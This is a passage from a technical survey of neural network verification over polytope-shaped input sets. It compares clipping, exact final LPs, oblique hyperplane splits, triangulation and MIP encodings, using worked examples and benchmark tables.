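The dual bound D(5) = 3 is exact because the point (1, 1) satisfies the constraint and has −z₂ = 3, so no lower bound on −z₂ can exceed 3. Zhou and colleagues prove the general case with a minimax theorem and note that the problem is a continuous knapsack problem, which is solved by packing divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight. The slowest step is sorting the n breakpoints, which takes O(n log n) operations. A single pass through the sorted list then finds where the slope changes sign. If the slope is still positive after the last breakpoint, no point of the box satisfies the inequality.

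A polytope defined by several inequalities may need only one beyond its bounding box. Two of the triangle's three inequalities, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, are sides of its box. Likewise, the set of d nonnegative inputs whose sum is at most 1 needs only one extra inequality, for any d. The method therefore concretizes each linear bound over this set exactly, without an LP solver.

### Several inequalities

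With m inequalities Gx + h ≤ 0, there is one multiplier for each, and the bound becomes

D(β) = (a + Gᵀβ)ᵀx̂ − Σⱼ |(a + Gᵀβ)ⱼ|εⱼ + c + βᵀh.

The maximum of this bound over all β ≥ 0 equals the LP minimum, by LP duality. Zhou and colleagues look for it by coordinate ascent. They start with all multipliers at zero and optimise them one at a time, keeping the others fixed. Each step solves the one-inequality problem again, with the weighted sum of the other rows of G added to *a*. They call the procedure complete clipping and make a single pass through the inequalities. No step lowers the bound, and every β ≥ 0 gives a valid one, so the verifier can stop at any time with a sound result.

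The result may still be below the LP minimum. Take the half of the triangle where x₂ ≤ x₁, with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and suppose the linear bound is 2 − x₁ − 2x₂. Its minimum is −1 over the square and 0.5 over the smaller triangle. Let β₁ be the multiplier for x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0 and β₂ the multiplier for x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0. With β₂ = 0, the bound rises from −1 to 0 as β₁ goes from 0 to 1, stays at 0 until β₁ = 2, and then falls. The procedure takes the first of the equally good values, β₁ = 1, which turns the function into 1 − x₂.

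The procedure next adjusts β₂. Over the square, 1 − x₂ has a minimum of 0, reached at points including (1, 1), where the new term β₂(x₂ − x₁) is also 0. No value of β₂ can therefore raise the minimum above 0. β₂ stays at 0, further passes change nothing, and the procedure ends with 0 instead of 0.5. To reach 0.5, both multipliers have to change together, to β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 0.5.

This is a known weakness of optimising one variable at a time when the function has kinks. Dlask and Werner (2020), in *A Class of Linear Programs Solvable by Coordinate-Wise Minimization*, give the example of minimising max{x − 2y, y − 2x}. The function falls without limit as x and y increase together, but at any point with x = y, changing only one makes it larger. *On Coordinate Minimization of Convex Piecewise-Affine Functions* (2017) notes that the method reaches the minimum of a convex function if the part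 with kinks is a sum of single-variable terms. In D(β), each kink comes from an input's coefficient, which usually depends on several multipliers, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

A better rule for choosing among tied values can help. If the procedure had taken the midpoint of the interval from 1 to 2, β₁ = 1.5, the next step would have found β₂ = 0.5 and the exact bound. Dlask and Werner report that a related algorithm can quickly get stuck at a very poor point when it doesn't follow a rule of this kind. But the ascent can also get stuck when there are no ties. With x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.1 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.1 as the two inequalities, every step has a single best value, and the ascent stops at −0.1, below the LP minimum of 0.3.

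The order of the inequalities matters too. Suppose the procedure takes middle values but begins with β₂. Any value from 0 to 2 leaves the bound at −1, so the procedure picks β₂ = 1. The best β₁ is then again 1.5, and the bound after the first pass is 0. The procedure reaches the exact bound only on a second pass, which lowers β₂ to 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues sort the inequalities by the distance of their boundaries from the centre of the box and process the nearest first. They tested this on one property of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Sorting tightened about 4% of 471 million bounds further. Half of these gained less than about 0.03%, but the largest gain was more than fortyfold. They also state a theorem that the order can change the set of points that satisfy all the inequalities. This can't be right, because an intersection of sets is the same in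 any order. The order does affect the bound from a single pass.

### Complete clipping against LP solvers

An inexact bound is worth accepting because it is faster to compute. On the same ACAS Xu property, Zhou and colleagues replaced their procedure with the commercial LP solver Gurobi and averaged over 30 million LPs.

| Method | Time | Mean error of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Complete clipping on a GPU | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 |
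| Gurobi, at most 1 iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 |
| Gurobi, at most 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 |
| Gurobi, no limit | 2.50 s | 0 |

For similar accuracy, complete clipping was about 880 times as fast as the LP solver, Gurobi. Limiting the solver's iterations saves little time, because most of its running time is spent preparing the problem. The comparison slightly favours Gurobi, since the times exclude setting up the LPs in Python.

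It is unclear what these times cover, because the main text gives them per round of the verifier and the appendix gives them per call. If each of 30 million LPs took 2.5 seconds, solving them one after another would take more than two years, so each time presumably covers a round with a large batch of LPs. In that case, the factor of 880 mainly measures the advantage of solving a batch on a GPU over solving it with a conventional solver on a CPU.

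They also tried PDLP, an LP solver from Google that can run on a GPU. It returned no solution in 81% of cases when limited to one iteration, and in 38% when limited to 20. They rejected it because a verifier needs a valid bound every time. But D(β) is a valid bound for any nonnegative multipliers, so a program that could read the solver's unfinished multipliers could still compute a bound from them.

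Complete clipping makes it practical to tighten intermediate bounds during the search. Existing verifiers usually compute these bounds once, at the start, and then optimise only the final bound. Zhou and colleagues store the linear bounds of the hidden neurons and concretise them again whenever there are new constraints. For a network with three hidden layers, this can take 0.3 seconds per part, compared with 10 seconds to recompute the linear bounds. However, the stored bounds of deeper layers still contain the errors of the old relaxations.

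Most of the constraints in their tests come from the search, for example from splitting a neuron, but the procedure accepts any linear inequality. The inequalities of I are the easiest to use because they apply to every part of the input set and contain no relaxation error.

Tightening every neuron isn't always worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues give each unstable neuron a score that combines the largest error of its relaxation, −ul/(u − l), with its estimated effect on the output, and tighten only the neurons with the highest scores. On an image classifier, tightening 20 neurons per layer took 4.2 seconds per image on average, and tightening all of them took 8.2 seconds. On a benchmark of small control networks, however, tightening every neuron took 7.7 seconds in total, and tightening none took 13.4 seconds. Memory use is also a limit, since it grows with the product of the number of parts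 in a batch, the width of the largest layer and the number of inequalities.

### Exact LPs on the final bound only

Fit-LRP, a method from a preprint by Yarbrough and colleagues, instead computes all intermediate bounds over the box and uses the inequalities only for the final bound, where it solves the LP exactly. It can also handle an input set with a hole if the user describes the set as a union of K polytopes P₁, …, P_K. The minimum of a linear function over a union is the smallest of its minima over the pieces, so K small LPs give the exact value.

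Their search starts with the bounding box of the whole set. For each box, a standard tool computes a linear lower bound on f, and an LP solver minimises it over the part of each Pᵢ that lies in the box. (They prove that f is negative, so their LPs maximise an upper bound instead.) If every LP is infeasible, the box contains no point of the input set, and the search discards it. If the smallest minimum is high enough to prove the claim, the box is verified. Otherwise, the search evaluates f at the point that gave this minimum. That point satisfies the inequalities, unlike the corner that the box formula would pick, so if f violates the claim there, the point is a real counterexample. If not, the search halves the box along its widest side.

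In the running example, the first LP has a minimum of −0.15, reached for instance at (1, 0). The network's output there is 0.1, so the point isn't a counterexample, and the program halves the square at x₁ = 0.5. In the right half the ReLU is always on, and the LP minimum is 0.1. In the left half z can be as large as 1, which makes the slope of the upper line 2/3 and the LP minimum −0.07. Halving this part at x₂ = 0.5 gives two quarters, each with an LP minimum of 0.1. The proof takes five boxes, while exact intermediate bounds would have proved the claim on the first box.

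Yarbrough and colleagues tested the method on three systems: the spacecraft benchmark with its eight claims, the two-link robot arm, and an epidemic that spreads over a network of eight nodes and ten edges. The arm has four state variables and a controller with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The epidemic would not die out without intervention, so a controller with four layers of 16 neurons has to suppress it. For the arm and the epidemic, the task is to show that a Lyapunov function decreases on each of its linear pieces, 3,068 for the arm and 2,710 for the epidemic. A few hundred of these pieces have a tiny hole around the resting point, where the decrease condition cannot hold strictly.

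The comparison covers four configurations. Two run Clip-and-Verify with complete clipping, one on each piece separately and the other on the whole domain at once on a GPU. The third also treats each piece separately but replaces Clip-and-Verify's final concretization with exact LPs. The fourth is the simple search described above. All four split the widest input, so the splitting rule doesn't affect the comparison. A piece that needs no splitting counts as one branch.

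| System | Configuration | Branches in total | Branches, worst piece | Time, one processor | Time, slowest piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Clip-and-Verify by piece | 28 | 6 | 6.6 s | 1.0 s |
| | Clip-and-Verify, whole domain, GPU | 21 | – | 7.5 s | – |
| | Clip-and-Verify with final LPs | 8 | 1 | 5.1 s | 0.7 s |
| | Simple search with final LPs | 8 | 1 | 3.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot arm | Clip-and-Verify by piece | 303,942 | 36,372 | 9,701 s | 103 s |
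| | Clip-and-Verify, whole domain, GPU | 56.5 million | – | 27,205 s | – |
| | Clip-and-Verify with final LPs | 167,795 | 2,198 | 8,806 s | 12 s |
| | Simple search with final LPs | 135,290 | 1,853 | 8,253 s | 8.9 s |
| Epidemic | Clip-and-Verify by piece | 474,538 | 42,543 | 6,078 s | 71 s |
| | Clip-and-Verify, whole domain, GPU | 127.3 million | – | 25,665 s | – |
| | Clip-and-Verify with final LPs | 366,869 | 38,125 | 5,791 s | 63 s |
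| | Simple search with final LPs | 38,356 | 909 | 4,178 s | 4.8 s |

The abstract reports the largest improvements, all from the epidemic. In its worst piece, the number of branches fell from 42,543 to 909, a factor of 47. The time for the slowest piece, which is how long the proof would take with unlimited processors, fell from 71 to 4.8 seconds, a factor of 15. The simple search on one CPU core was 6.1 times as fast as Clip-and-Verify on a GPU.

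### How much of the gain comes from the LPs

We can learn little about exact LPs from the comparison with the GPU, because the GPU run solves a different problem. It treats the whole domain at once, so the verifier has to relax both the gradient of the Lyapunov function and the system's dynamics, and also handle the exclusion around the resting point. On a single piece, the gradient is a known constant and only the dynamics need relaxing. Clip-and-Verify run piece by piece on one CPU core was already 4.2 times as fast as the GPU run on the epidemic and 2.8 times as fast on the robot arm. Yarbrough and colleagues acknowledge that the division into pieces provides much of the advantage. They did not run Clip-and-Verify piece by piece on a GPU, which would have been the natural comparison.

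The factors of 47 and 15 compare Clip-and-Verify with the simple search, but the two programs differ in more than the last step. The third configuration changes only the LPs in Clip-and-Verify, so it isolates their effect. On the epidemic, it reduced the branches in the worst piece only from 42,543 to 38,125 and the time for the slowest piece from 71 to 63 seconds. Most of the improvement must therefore come from another difference between the programs. This is surprising, because the simple search doesn't use the inequalities for the intermediate bounds, which by itself should make its bounds looser. The paper doesn't explain this result.

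Total time also fell much less than the number of branches. With only the final step replaced, the time on one processor fell by 9% on the robot arm and 5% on the epidemic. On the epidemic, the simple search needed one-twelfth as many branches as Clip-and-Verify but only 31% less time, because each branch took about 0.11 seconds instead of 0.013. Part of that time is presumably a fixed overhead for each piece, which the program incurs even when the piece needs no splitting.

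The robot arm provides better evidence for exact LPs. One of its pieces has 11 faces that are not parallel to an axis, and the Lyapunov function decreases there by a margin of only 0.000053, the smallest in the system. Clip-and-Verify's final bound on this piece was 1.5 times looser than the exact one. Replacing only the last step with exact LPs cut the number of branches from 36,372 to 1,890 and the time from 103 to 10.4 seconds. The LPs can be expected to help here because a single pass of coordinate ascent is least reliable when many oblique inequalities interact, and a loose bound does the most harm when the margin is small.

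On the spacecraft, the difference has a simpler cause. Clip-and-Verify starts using the inequalities only after the first split, so its first bound is the box bound, which does not prove the four claims about diagonal sides. It then needs six branches to settle each claim, while the exact LP needs one. Most of that gap is due to a single inequality, the one for the side in question, so applying the formula for one inequality before the first split should have removed most of the gap without an LP.

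### Approximate constraints everywhere or exact ones at the end

Zhou and colleagues argue that loose intermediate bounds weaken the relaxation of the whole network, and that improving only the final layer cannot undo this. At every layer, they therefore use constraints that are slightly inexact but quick to compute. Yarbrough and colleagues reply that tightening the hidden layers soon brings diminishing returns, whereas a few exact LPs at the end take little time and avoid many splits.

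For the diminishing returns, they cite *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which computed the best bound that any method relaxing each layer separately can give. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years. This bound on how far an image can change before the classifier errs was only slightly better than the bound from a much faster method. Known attacks still needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the bound guaranteed to be safe.

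This result is weaker support than it looks. The input sets in those experiments were boxes, so there were no inequalities between inputs to use. Salman and colleagues therefore did not test a change like the one that helps the third method in the running example, which replaces the square with the triangle when it bounds z. They also measured single relaxations without splitting, so they did not measure how much a slightly tighter bound helps in branch and bound, where it can settle a part early and avoid all the splits below it. The barrier also applies to a final LP, because the linear bound that the LP minimises comes from the same layer-by-layer relaxation.

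Whether the inequality helps more in the intermediate bounds or in the final LP depends on where the network combines the inputs that the inequality constrains. For example, let f(x) = 0.1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.2) on the triangle. The neuron sums the inputs and is always off on the triangle, so f is 0.1 throughout. Over the square, however, the neuron is unstable, and the linear lower bound on f is 0.1 − 0.4(x₁ + x₂). Solving the final LP exactly raises the minimum of this bound from −0.7 to −0.3, which is still too low to prove the claim. Using the inequality to tighten the intermediate bound proves it, because the tighter bound shows that the neuron is off.

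Now suppose f(x) = 1.1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Each neuron depends on one input, and the box gives its exact range. Both neurons are always active, so there is no relaxation error and tightening the intermediate bounds would not help. The two inputs are combined only at the output, where the final LP raises the minimum from −0.9 to 0.1. The spacecraft benchmark resembles this case because its controller is linear and nearly all of the error comes from the last step. In most networks, the first hidden layer mixes all the inputs, so an inequality between inputs can help with both the intermediate bounds and the final LP.

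The two approaches can be combined, as in the third configuration. For some polytopes, every neuron's linear bounds can be concretized exactly without an LP, either with the formula for one inequality or, when I has few vertices, by evaluating the bounds at the vertices.

Listing vertices might be practical even for the hardest piece of the robot arm. Its 11 oblique faces and the eight sides of a box in four dimensions allow at most 152 vertices, by the upper bound theorem. Computing exact upper and lower bounds for all 256 hidden neurons of the controller would take about 311,000 multiplications, plus updating the vertices after each split. In the eight dimensions of the epidemic, the same number of oblique faces would allow up to 10,395 vertices, making LPs or coordinate ascent more attractive. Neither group tested vertex lists, and Yarbrough and colleagues did not include a run with exact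 intermediate bounds, so it is still unknown how many of the remaining branches such bounds would eliminate.

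## Splitting the input set into smaller pieces

When branch and bound splits a box around a polytope I, some parts contain no point of I and others overlap it only slightly. The verifier saves work by discarding the parts outside I and shrinking the rest.

### Discarding boxes that miss the polytope

A box with centre x̂ and radii ε contains no point with aᵀx ≤ b exactly when the smallest value of aᵀx on the box is already too large:

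aᵀx̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ|εⱼ > b.

Zhou and colleagues count such a box as verified because it contains no input that could violate the claim. In the running example, the smallest value of x₁ + x₂ on the box [0.75, 1] × [0.5, 1] is 1.25, so this box misses the triangle.

The test removes a larger share of the boxes when there are more inputs. Halving every side of the d-dimensional unit cube gives 2ᵈ boxes. If k of the inputs are in their upper halves, their sum is at least k/2, so the box meets the simplex only when k is at most 2. With ten inputs, 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 boxes remain, and 45 of those touch the simplex at a single point. The verifier never has to create most of the other boxes, because it can discard a box as soon as three inputs are in their upper halves.

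With several inequalities, a box can pass the test for each one and still contain no point of I. For example, let I be the half of the triangle where x₂ ≤ x₁, and take the box [0.4, 0.6] × [0.55, 0.65]. The point (0.6, 0.55) satisfies x₂ ≤ x₁, and (0.4, 0.55) satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. But adding the two inequalities gives x₂ ≤ 0.5, which is false everywhere in the box. Solving an LP with the inequalities of I and the sides of the box as constraints shows that the two sets don't intersect. Yarbrough and colleagues don't need an extra LP, because the one they solve for the final bound also shows whether the box contains any point of I.

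Keeping a box that lies entirely outside the polytope is sound but wastes time. Further splitting eventually removes it, because each point in the box violates some inequality, and all points in a small enough box around that point violate the same one.

### Relaxed clipping

Relaxed clipping shrinks a box that lies partly outside a half-space. Suppose the inequality is aᵀx ≤ b, and let rᵢ be the smallest value that the terms of the other inputs can add up to, which is the sum of aⱼx̂ⱼ − |aⱼ|εⱼ over all j ≠ i. Then aᵢxᵢ can be at most b − rᵢ, and therefore

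xᵢ ≤ (b − rᵢ)/aᵢ if aᵢ > 0,

xᵢ ≥ (b − rᵢ)/aᵢ if aᵢ < 0.

The verifier replaces a limit only with a tighter one, and it does not change the limits on xᵢ if aᵢ = 0. If the box intersects the half-space, the result is the smallest box containing the part of the original box that satisfies the inequality. The running time is proportional to the number of inputs, since the verifier can compute the full sum once and subtract one term for each i.

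For the triangle's inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the update limits each variable to at most 1 minus the other's lower limit. Both lower limits are 0 on the unit square, so the update leaves the square unchanged. After a split at x₁ = 0.5, the right half has a lower limit of 0.5 for x₁, so x₂ ≤ 0.5 and the box shrinks from [0.5, 1] × [0, 1] to [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5]. The left half stays the same.

An inequality can therefore become useful only after a split. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues split each box first and then clip the two halves. (Their pseudocode for several constraints describes its input as Ax ≤ c, but the formula in it is for Ax + c ≤ 0. Anyone who passes the triangle's inequality with c = 1 instead of c = −1 gets x₁ ≤ −1, an empty box, and would accept any claim.)

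Relaxed clipping works well when inequalities tie inputs closely together. The readings of the two sensors from earlier differ by at most 0.01. Halving the range of x₁ and clipping gives the boxes [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.51] and [0.5, 1] × [0.49, 1], so a single split nearly halves both ranges. With five such pairs, 32 boxes give about the same resolution as 1,024 boxes without clipping.

Applying the inequalities one at a time works less well when a limit depends on several of them together. On the unit square, neither x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 nor x₁ ≤ x₂ shrinks the box by itself. Together they imply 2x₁ ≤ 1, so x₁ is at most 0.5, but the verifier never finds this limit by applying them separately, however often it repeats them. Finding the smallest box requires solving two LPs for each input, as for the bounding box of I.

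Zhou and colleagues describe a parallel and a sequential way to tighten a box using several inequalities. The parallel version applies every inequality to the original box and keeps the tightest limits, which suits a GPU. The sequential version updates the box after each inequality, so later ones can use the new limits. For example, if x₁ ≤ 0.5 comes before x₂ ≤ x₁ on the unit square, the sequential version finds x₂ ≤ 0.5 in one pass, while the parallel version leaves x₂ ≤ 1. Repeated passes may keep shrinking the box without ever reaching the tightest one. The inequalities x₂ ≤ x₁ and 2x₁ ≤ x₂ leave only the point (0, 0) of the unit square, but each pass only halves the box.

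### Clipping and the final bound in the triangle

The table shows the earlier proof of the running example with clipping added. That proof uses an LP to minimise the linear bound on f over each box.

| Box | After clipping | Range of z | Minimum of the bound over the clipped box | Minimum over its part of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] × [0, 1] | Unchanged | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.15 |
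| [0.5, 1] × [0, 1] | [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5] | 0 to 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| [0, 0.5] × [0, 1] | Unchanged | −0.5 to 1 | −0.4 | −0.07 |
| [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] | Unchanged | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| [0, 0.5] × [0.5, 1] | Unchanged | 0 to 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

As before, the proof ends with three boxes: the right half and the two left quarters. Clipping shrank one box but didn't shorten the proof, because the LP's constraints already exclude everything outside the triangle.

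Without the LP, only the lower left quarter passes. The other two boxes contain part of the slanted edge, and clipping can't remove their top right corners. If a box contains a segment of this edge with horizontal length s, then x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 + s at the box's top right corner. Since f is nonnegative only where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.1, the box passes only if s is at most 0.1. Covering the edge therefore takes at least ten boxes. If each split halves the longer side, or x₁ when the sides are equal, there are 23 boxes at the end.

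This number grows as the margin shrinks. Lowering the constant in f from 0.6 towards 0.5 lowers the minimum of f on the triangle from 0.1 towards 0.

| Minimum of f on the triangle | Final boxes with the LP | Final boxes with relaxed clipping alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 191 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1,535 |
| 0 | 3 | Never finishes |

The number of boxes grows faster in higher dimensions. For a d-dimensional simplex and the same function of the sum, with minimum m, each box that passes can cover at most a fraction m^(d−1) of the slanted face. With five inputs and a minimum of 0.1, the proof therefore needs at least 10,000 boxes. Yarbrough and colleagues warn that a verifier may never terminate if it uses axis-aligned splits to approximate oblique constraints, which are those not parallel to an axis. The last row of the table is an example. Complete clipping also avoids the problem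 here because it is exact for a single inequality.

### How much clipping helped on benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested Clip-and-Verify on problems from the annual verification competition. The table covers three benchmarks where the verifier splits the inputs: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), ACAS Xu (aircraft networks), and nn4sys (networks that perform tasks in computer systems).

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping before the split | Relaxed clipping after the split | Complete clipping |
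|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million parts, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million parts, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million parts, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of parts by 96%, 79% and 52% on the three benchmarks. The time fell by only 27% on lsnc and rose by 80% on nn4sys, so relaxed clipping was faster on two of the three. The times without clipping appear to come from the competition's 2024 report and may have been measured on different hardware, so the number of parts is the safer comparison. With clipping, the verifier proved 139 claims instead of 138 on ACAS Xu, and the same number on lsnc (40) and nn4sys (194).

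Clipping made more difference on harder control problems. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion parts, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. When the region of states was larger, only complete clipping finished in time, after 29 hours.

Clipping also led to more proofs on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons instead of inputs. Adding it to BICCOS, a verifier that derives extra constraints during the search, raised the number of proved claims from 121 to 131 on one benchmark and from 138 to 144 on another. On a vision transformer, clipping halved the average time and reduced the number of parts by nearly 45%.

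These results do not measure how much a user's own input inequalities help, because most of the constraints came from the search. Some come from the final bound, which lets the verifier clip away inputs where the bound already proves the claim. Others come from neuron splits, because a neuron's linear upper bound must be nonnegative wherever a branch assumes the neuron is on. The quadrotor problems come closest to a non-box input set, since they restrict the states to a level set of a Lyapunov function. But that restriction is nonlinear, so a verifier has to relax it before using it for clipping.

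The user's inequalities and the constraints from the search can complement each other. In the running example, the first bound, 0.6 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂), proves the claim where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8, leaving only the strip 0.8 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. In the left half of the square, x₁ is at most 0.5, so clipping with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8 gives x₂ ≥ 0.3. The neuron's range narrows to −0.2 ≤ z ≤ 1, and the linear bound becomes 0.85 − (5/6)(x₁ + x₂). Its minimum under x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 is about 0.017, which proves the claim for the left half without splitting it, so the proof ends with two boxes instead of three.

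### Splitting along oblique hyperplanes

Halving an input's interval can't follow an oblique boundary where a neuron switches on. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) proposes splitting along that boundary. The paper's program, DCut, picks an unstable neuron and uses the linear bounds on its value to divide the input set into up to three parts: one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and the strip between them. If the bounds coincide, as they always do in the first hidden layer, two parts are enough.

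Hjort and Rezine illustrate the method with the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which computes the larger of two nonnegative inputs. The property to verify is that the output is at most 1 on the unit square, but linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. If the verifier halves the interval of x₁ n times, always keeping the half next to 1, the second neuron is still unstable and the bound is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is above 1 for every n. Halving the interval of x₂ as well doesn't bring the bound down to 1, because the second neuron remains unstable on the piece containing the corner (1, 1).

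DCut splits the square along x₁ = x₂ and introduces new coordinates, one proportional to x₂ − x₁ and the other to x₁ + x₂. Small LPs find the range of each coordinate over each half, and an extra linear layer in front of the network converts them back to the original inputs. The rotated box is larger than the half-square it encloses, so the bound over the box is still 1.5, but the analysis proves that the second neuron is on in this half. DCut then repeats the analysis in the original coordinates with that neuron fixed, finds that the output equals x₂, and obtains the bound 1. It handles the other half the same way.

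The example is an extreme case because the claim has no margin. Ordinary halving would prove any upper bound above 1, such as 1.001, after finitely many splits.

DCut keeps a list of the inequalities that define each part and includes them in its LPs. Hjort and Rezine define the input set by one interval per input, but starting the list with the inequalities of I would extend the method to a polytope. In the running example, DCut would then cut along x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. In the part where the neuron is on, the LPs would limit x₁ + x₂ to between 0.5 and 1, so f would be at least 0.1. In the other part, f is 0.6. This one split would complete the proof. Without the triangle's inequality, x₁ + x₂ could reach 2 and the proof would fail.

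The experiments compare DCut with ReluVal, an older verifier that halves input intervals, on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. DCut analysed fewer parts than ReluVal in 93.5% of the cases but was faster in only 11.6%, because it has to solve LPs. It verified 17,532 parts in one case, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal, and 64 in another, compared with 33,000. DCut took less than 10 seconds in about 91% of the cases.

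The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the oblique cuts. DCut builds on ReluVal's code but uses the linear relaxation of a later program, Neurify, so tighter bounds may explain some of the reduction. The tests also don't include α,β-CROWN or any other current tool. Hjort and Rezine expect the cuts to help most when a claim depends on a strong correlation between inputs, which is typical of the polytopes considered here, but they did not test this.

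### Cutting the polytope into simplices

A triangulation divides a polytope into simplices, each with d + 1 vertices in d dimensions, so a verifier could quickly evaluate linear bounds at the vertices. To split a simplex, the verifier would add a vertex at the midpoint of the longest edge. Each half would have this new vertex and all the old ones except a different endpoint of that edge. No piece would extend outside I, so the verifier would not need to discard or clip any.

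Triangulation can produce too many simplices. Dividing a d-dimensional cube according to the order of its coordinates gives d! simplices, which is more than 3.6 million for ten inputs. Triangulation is therefore practical mainly for polytopes with few dimensions, or with only a few more vertices than a simplex.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) also use a triangulation, but of a grid of states rather than the input set. They study neural feedback systems, in which a network repeatedly controls a physical system, and use the triangulation to bound the system's nonlinear dynamics. They compute a lower and an upper value at each grid point and interpolate between these values over the simplices of the triangulation.

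Standard bound propagation needs linear bounds over a box, so a single linear function aᵀx + β then replaces the interpolated lower surface. For any slope a, β is the smallest value of L(p) − aᵀp over the grid points p, where L(p) is the lower value at p. This keeps the function at or below every grid value, and gradient methods can search for a good slope. The reachability method encloses the set of initial states in its bounding box, which loses any oblique constraints on those states at the start. The CLIPPER algorithm then splits boxes along axis-aligned planes.

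CLIPPER produced results on 10 of 12 competition problems, two more than the next best tool, CORA. It proved six of the eight true claims and computed the reachable states for the four problems with false claims. CORA was faster on three problems where the reachable set rotates. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the boxes cause the difference, for the reason given earlier.

CLIPPER can also split the set of states at a later time step. In a test on two problems, each split into 96 parts, this reduced the volume of the final box by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 compared with splitting only the initial states, and took 25% and 15% longer. A similar split could use the inequalities of an input polytope if the verifier stored them with each part, but CLIPPER stores only axis-aligned constraints on the states.

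### Tiling a region with polytopes

Sometimes the input set has to be divided before the search begins, because it is not convex. Yarbrough and colleagues arrange the four convex pieces of the spacecraft region around its square hole like the blades of a pinwheel. If the hole is the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −h and h, one such arrangement is

- x₁ ≥ h and x₂ ≥ −h
- x₂ ≥ h and x₁ ≤ h
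- x₁ ≤ −h and x₂ ≤ h
- x₂ ≤ −h and x₁ ≥ −h

Each tile adds two inequalities to those of the octagons, and the tiles overlap only on their boundaries. For a box-shaped hole in d dimensions, 2d convex tiles are enough. The first tile contains the points with x₁ ≥ h, and the second contains those with x₁ ≤ −h. The next two divide the remaining points in the same way, with x₂ ≥ h in one and x₂ ≤ −h in the other, and so on for each coordinate.

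The tiles can also follow the pieces on which a network is linear. Wayment and colleagues extended Hyperlyve to Lyapunov functions with several hidden layers. The domain may be any convex polytope that contains the resting point. The program finds these pieces and intersects them with the domain, so no tile extends outside it.

To find the tiles, the program starts in one region and identifies its non-redundant inequalities, which correspond to the region's facets. Crossing a facet switches a neuron on or off and leads to a neighbouring region, where the program repeats the step. Inside each region of the first layer, the neurons of the second layer are linear before their ReLUs, so their boundaries divide the region further. The program can process these subdivisions in parallel because they are independent. Wayment and colleagues report that the program lists the regions over 150 times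 as fast as competing tools.

The method also works when many boundaries meet at one point. Some other programs assume that at most d hyperplanes meet at any point in d dimensions, but in a Lyapunov network many hyperplanes pass through the resting point. In one example with two inputs and eight neurons, the program finds 16 regions, the number that eight lines through one point would create. Ten of these regions violate a Lyapunov condition, and the program returns counterexamples for further training.

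The dynamics and the controller are still nonlinear on each tile, so a tile may need its own branch-and-bound search. Wayment and colleagues also prove that verifying such Lyapunov functions is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time.

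## Exact encodings and reformulations of the input polytope

A verifier can work with the polytope itself instead of correcting bounds over boxes. It can pass the inequalities Ax ≤ b to an exact solver or keep them as constraints while it propagates the input set through the network. The user can also rewrite the problem as an equivalent one that a tool built for boxes can solve. All these approaches represent I exactly, but some require much more work from the verifier than others.

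### Extra rows in a solver

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the MIP uses a variable y for the output and a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. With δ = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z cannot be positive. The inequalities of I are simply extra rows. Using the bounds on z from the unit square, the running example becomes

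minimise 0.6 − y subject to

x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1,

z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5,

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 1.5δ, y ≤ z + 0.5(1 − δ),

δ = 0 or 1.

The objective is 0.6 when δ = 0 and 1.1 − x₁ − x₂ when δ = 1. The second expression is at least 0.1 on the triangle, so the minimum is 0.1 and the claim holds. If the minimum were negative, the solver would also return an input in I that attains it.

The box is still needed alongside the polytope's constraints because the encoding needs numerical values for l and u before the solver starts. The box formula computes these quickly, whereas finding the exact range of a deep neuron over I requires solving a MIP. The bounds also determine how much the solver has to search. The solver usually starts by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, and eliminating δ from the inequalities then gives the upper line of the linear relaxation.

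| Bounds on z | Source | Minimum with δ between 0 and 1 | Minimum with δ = 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
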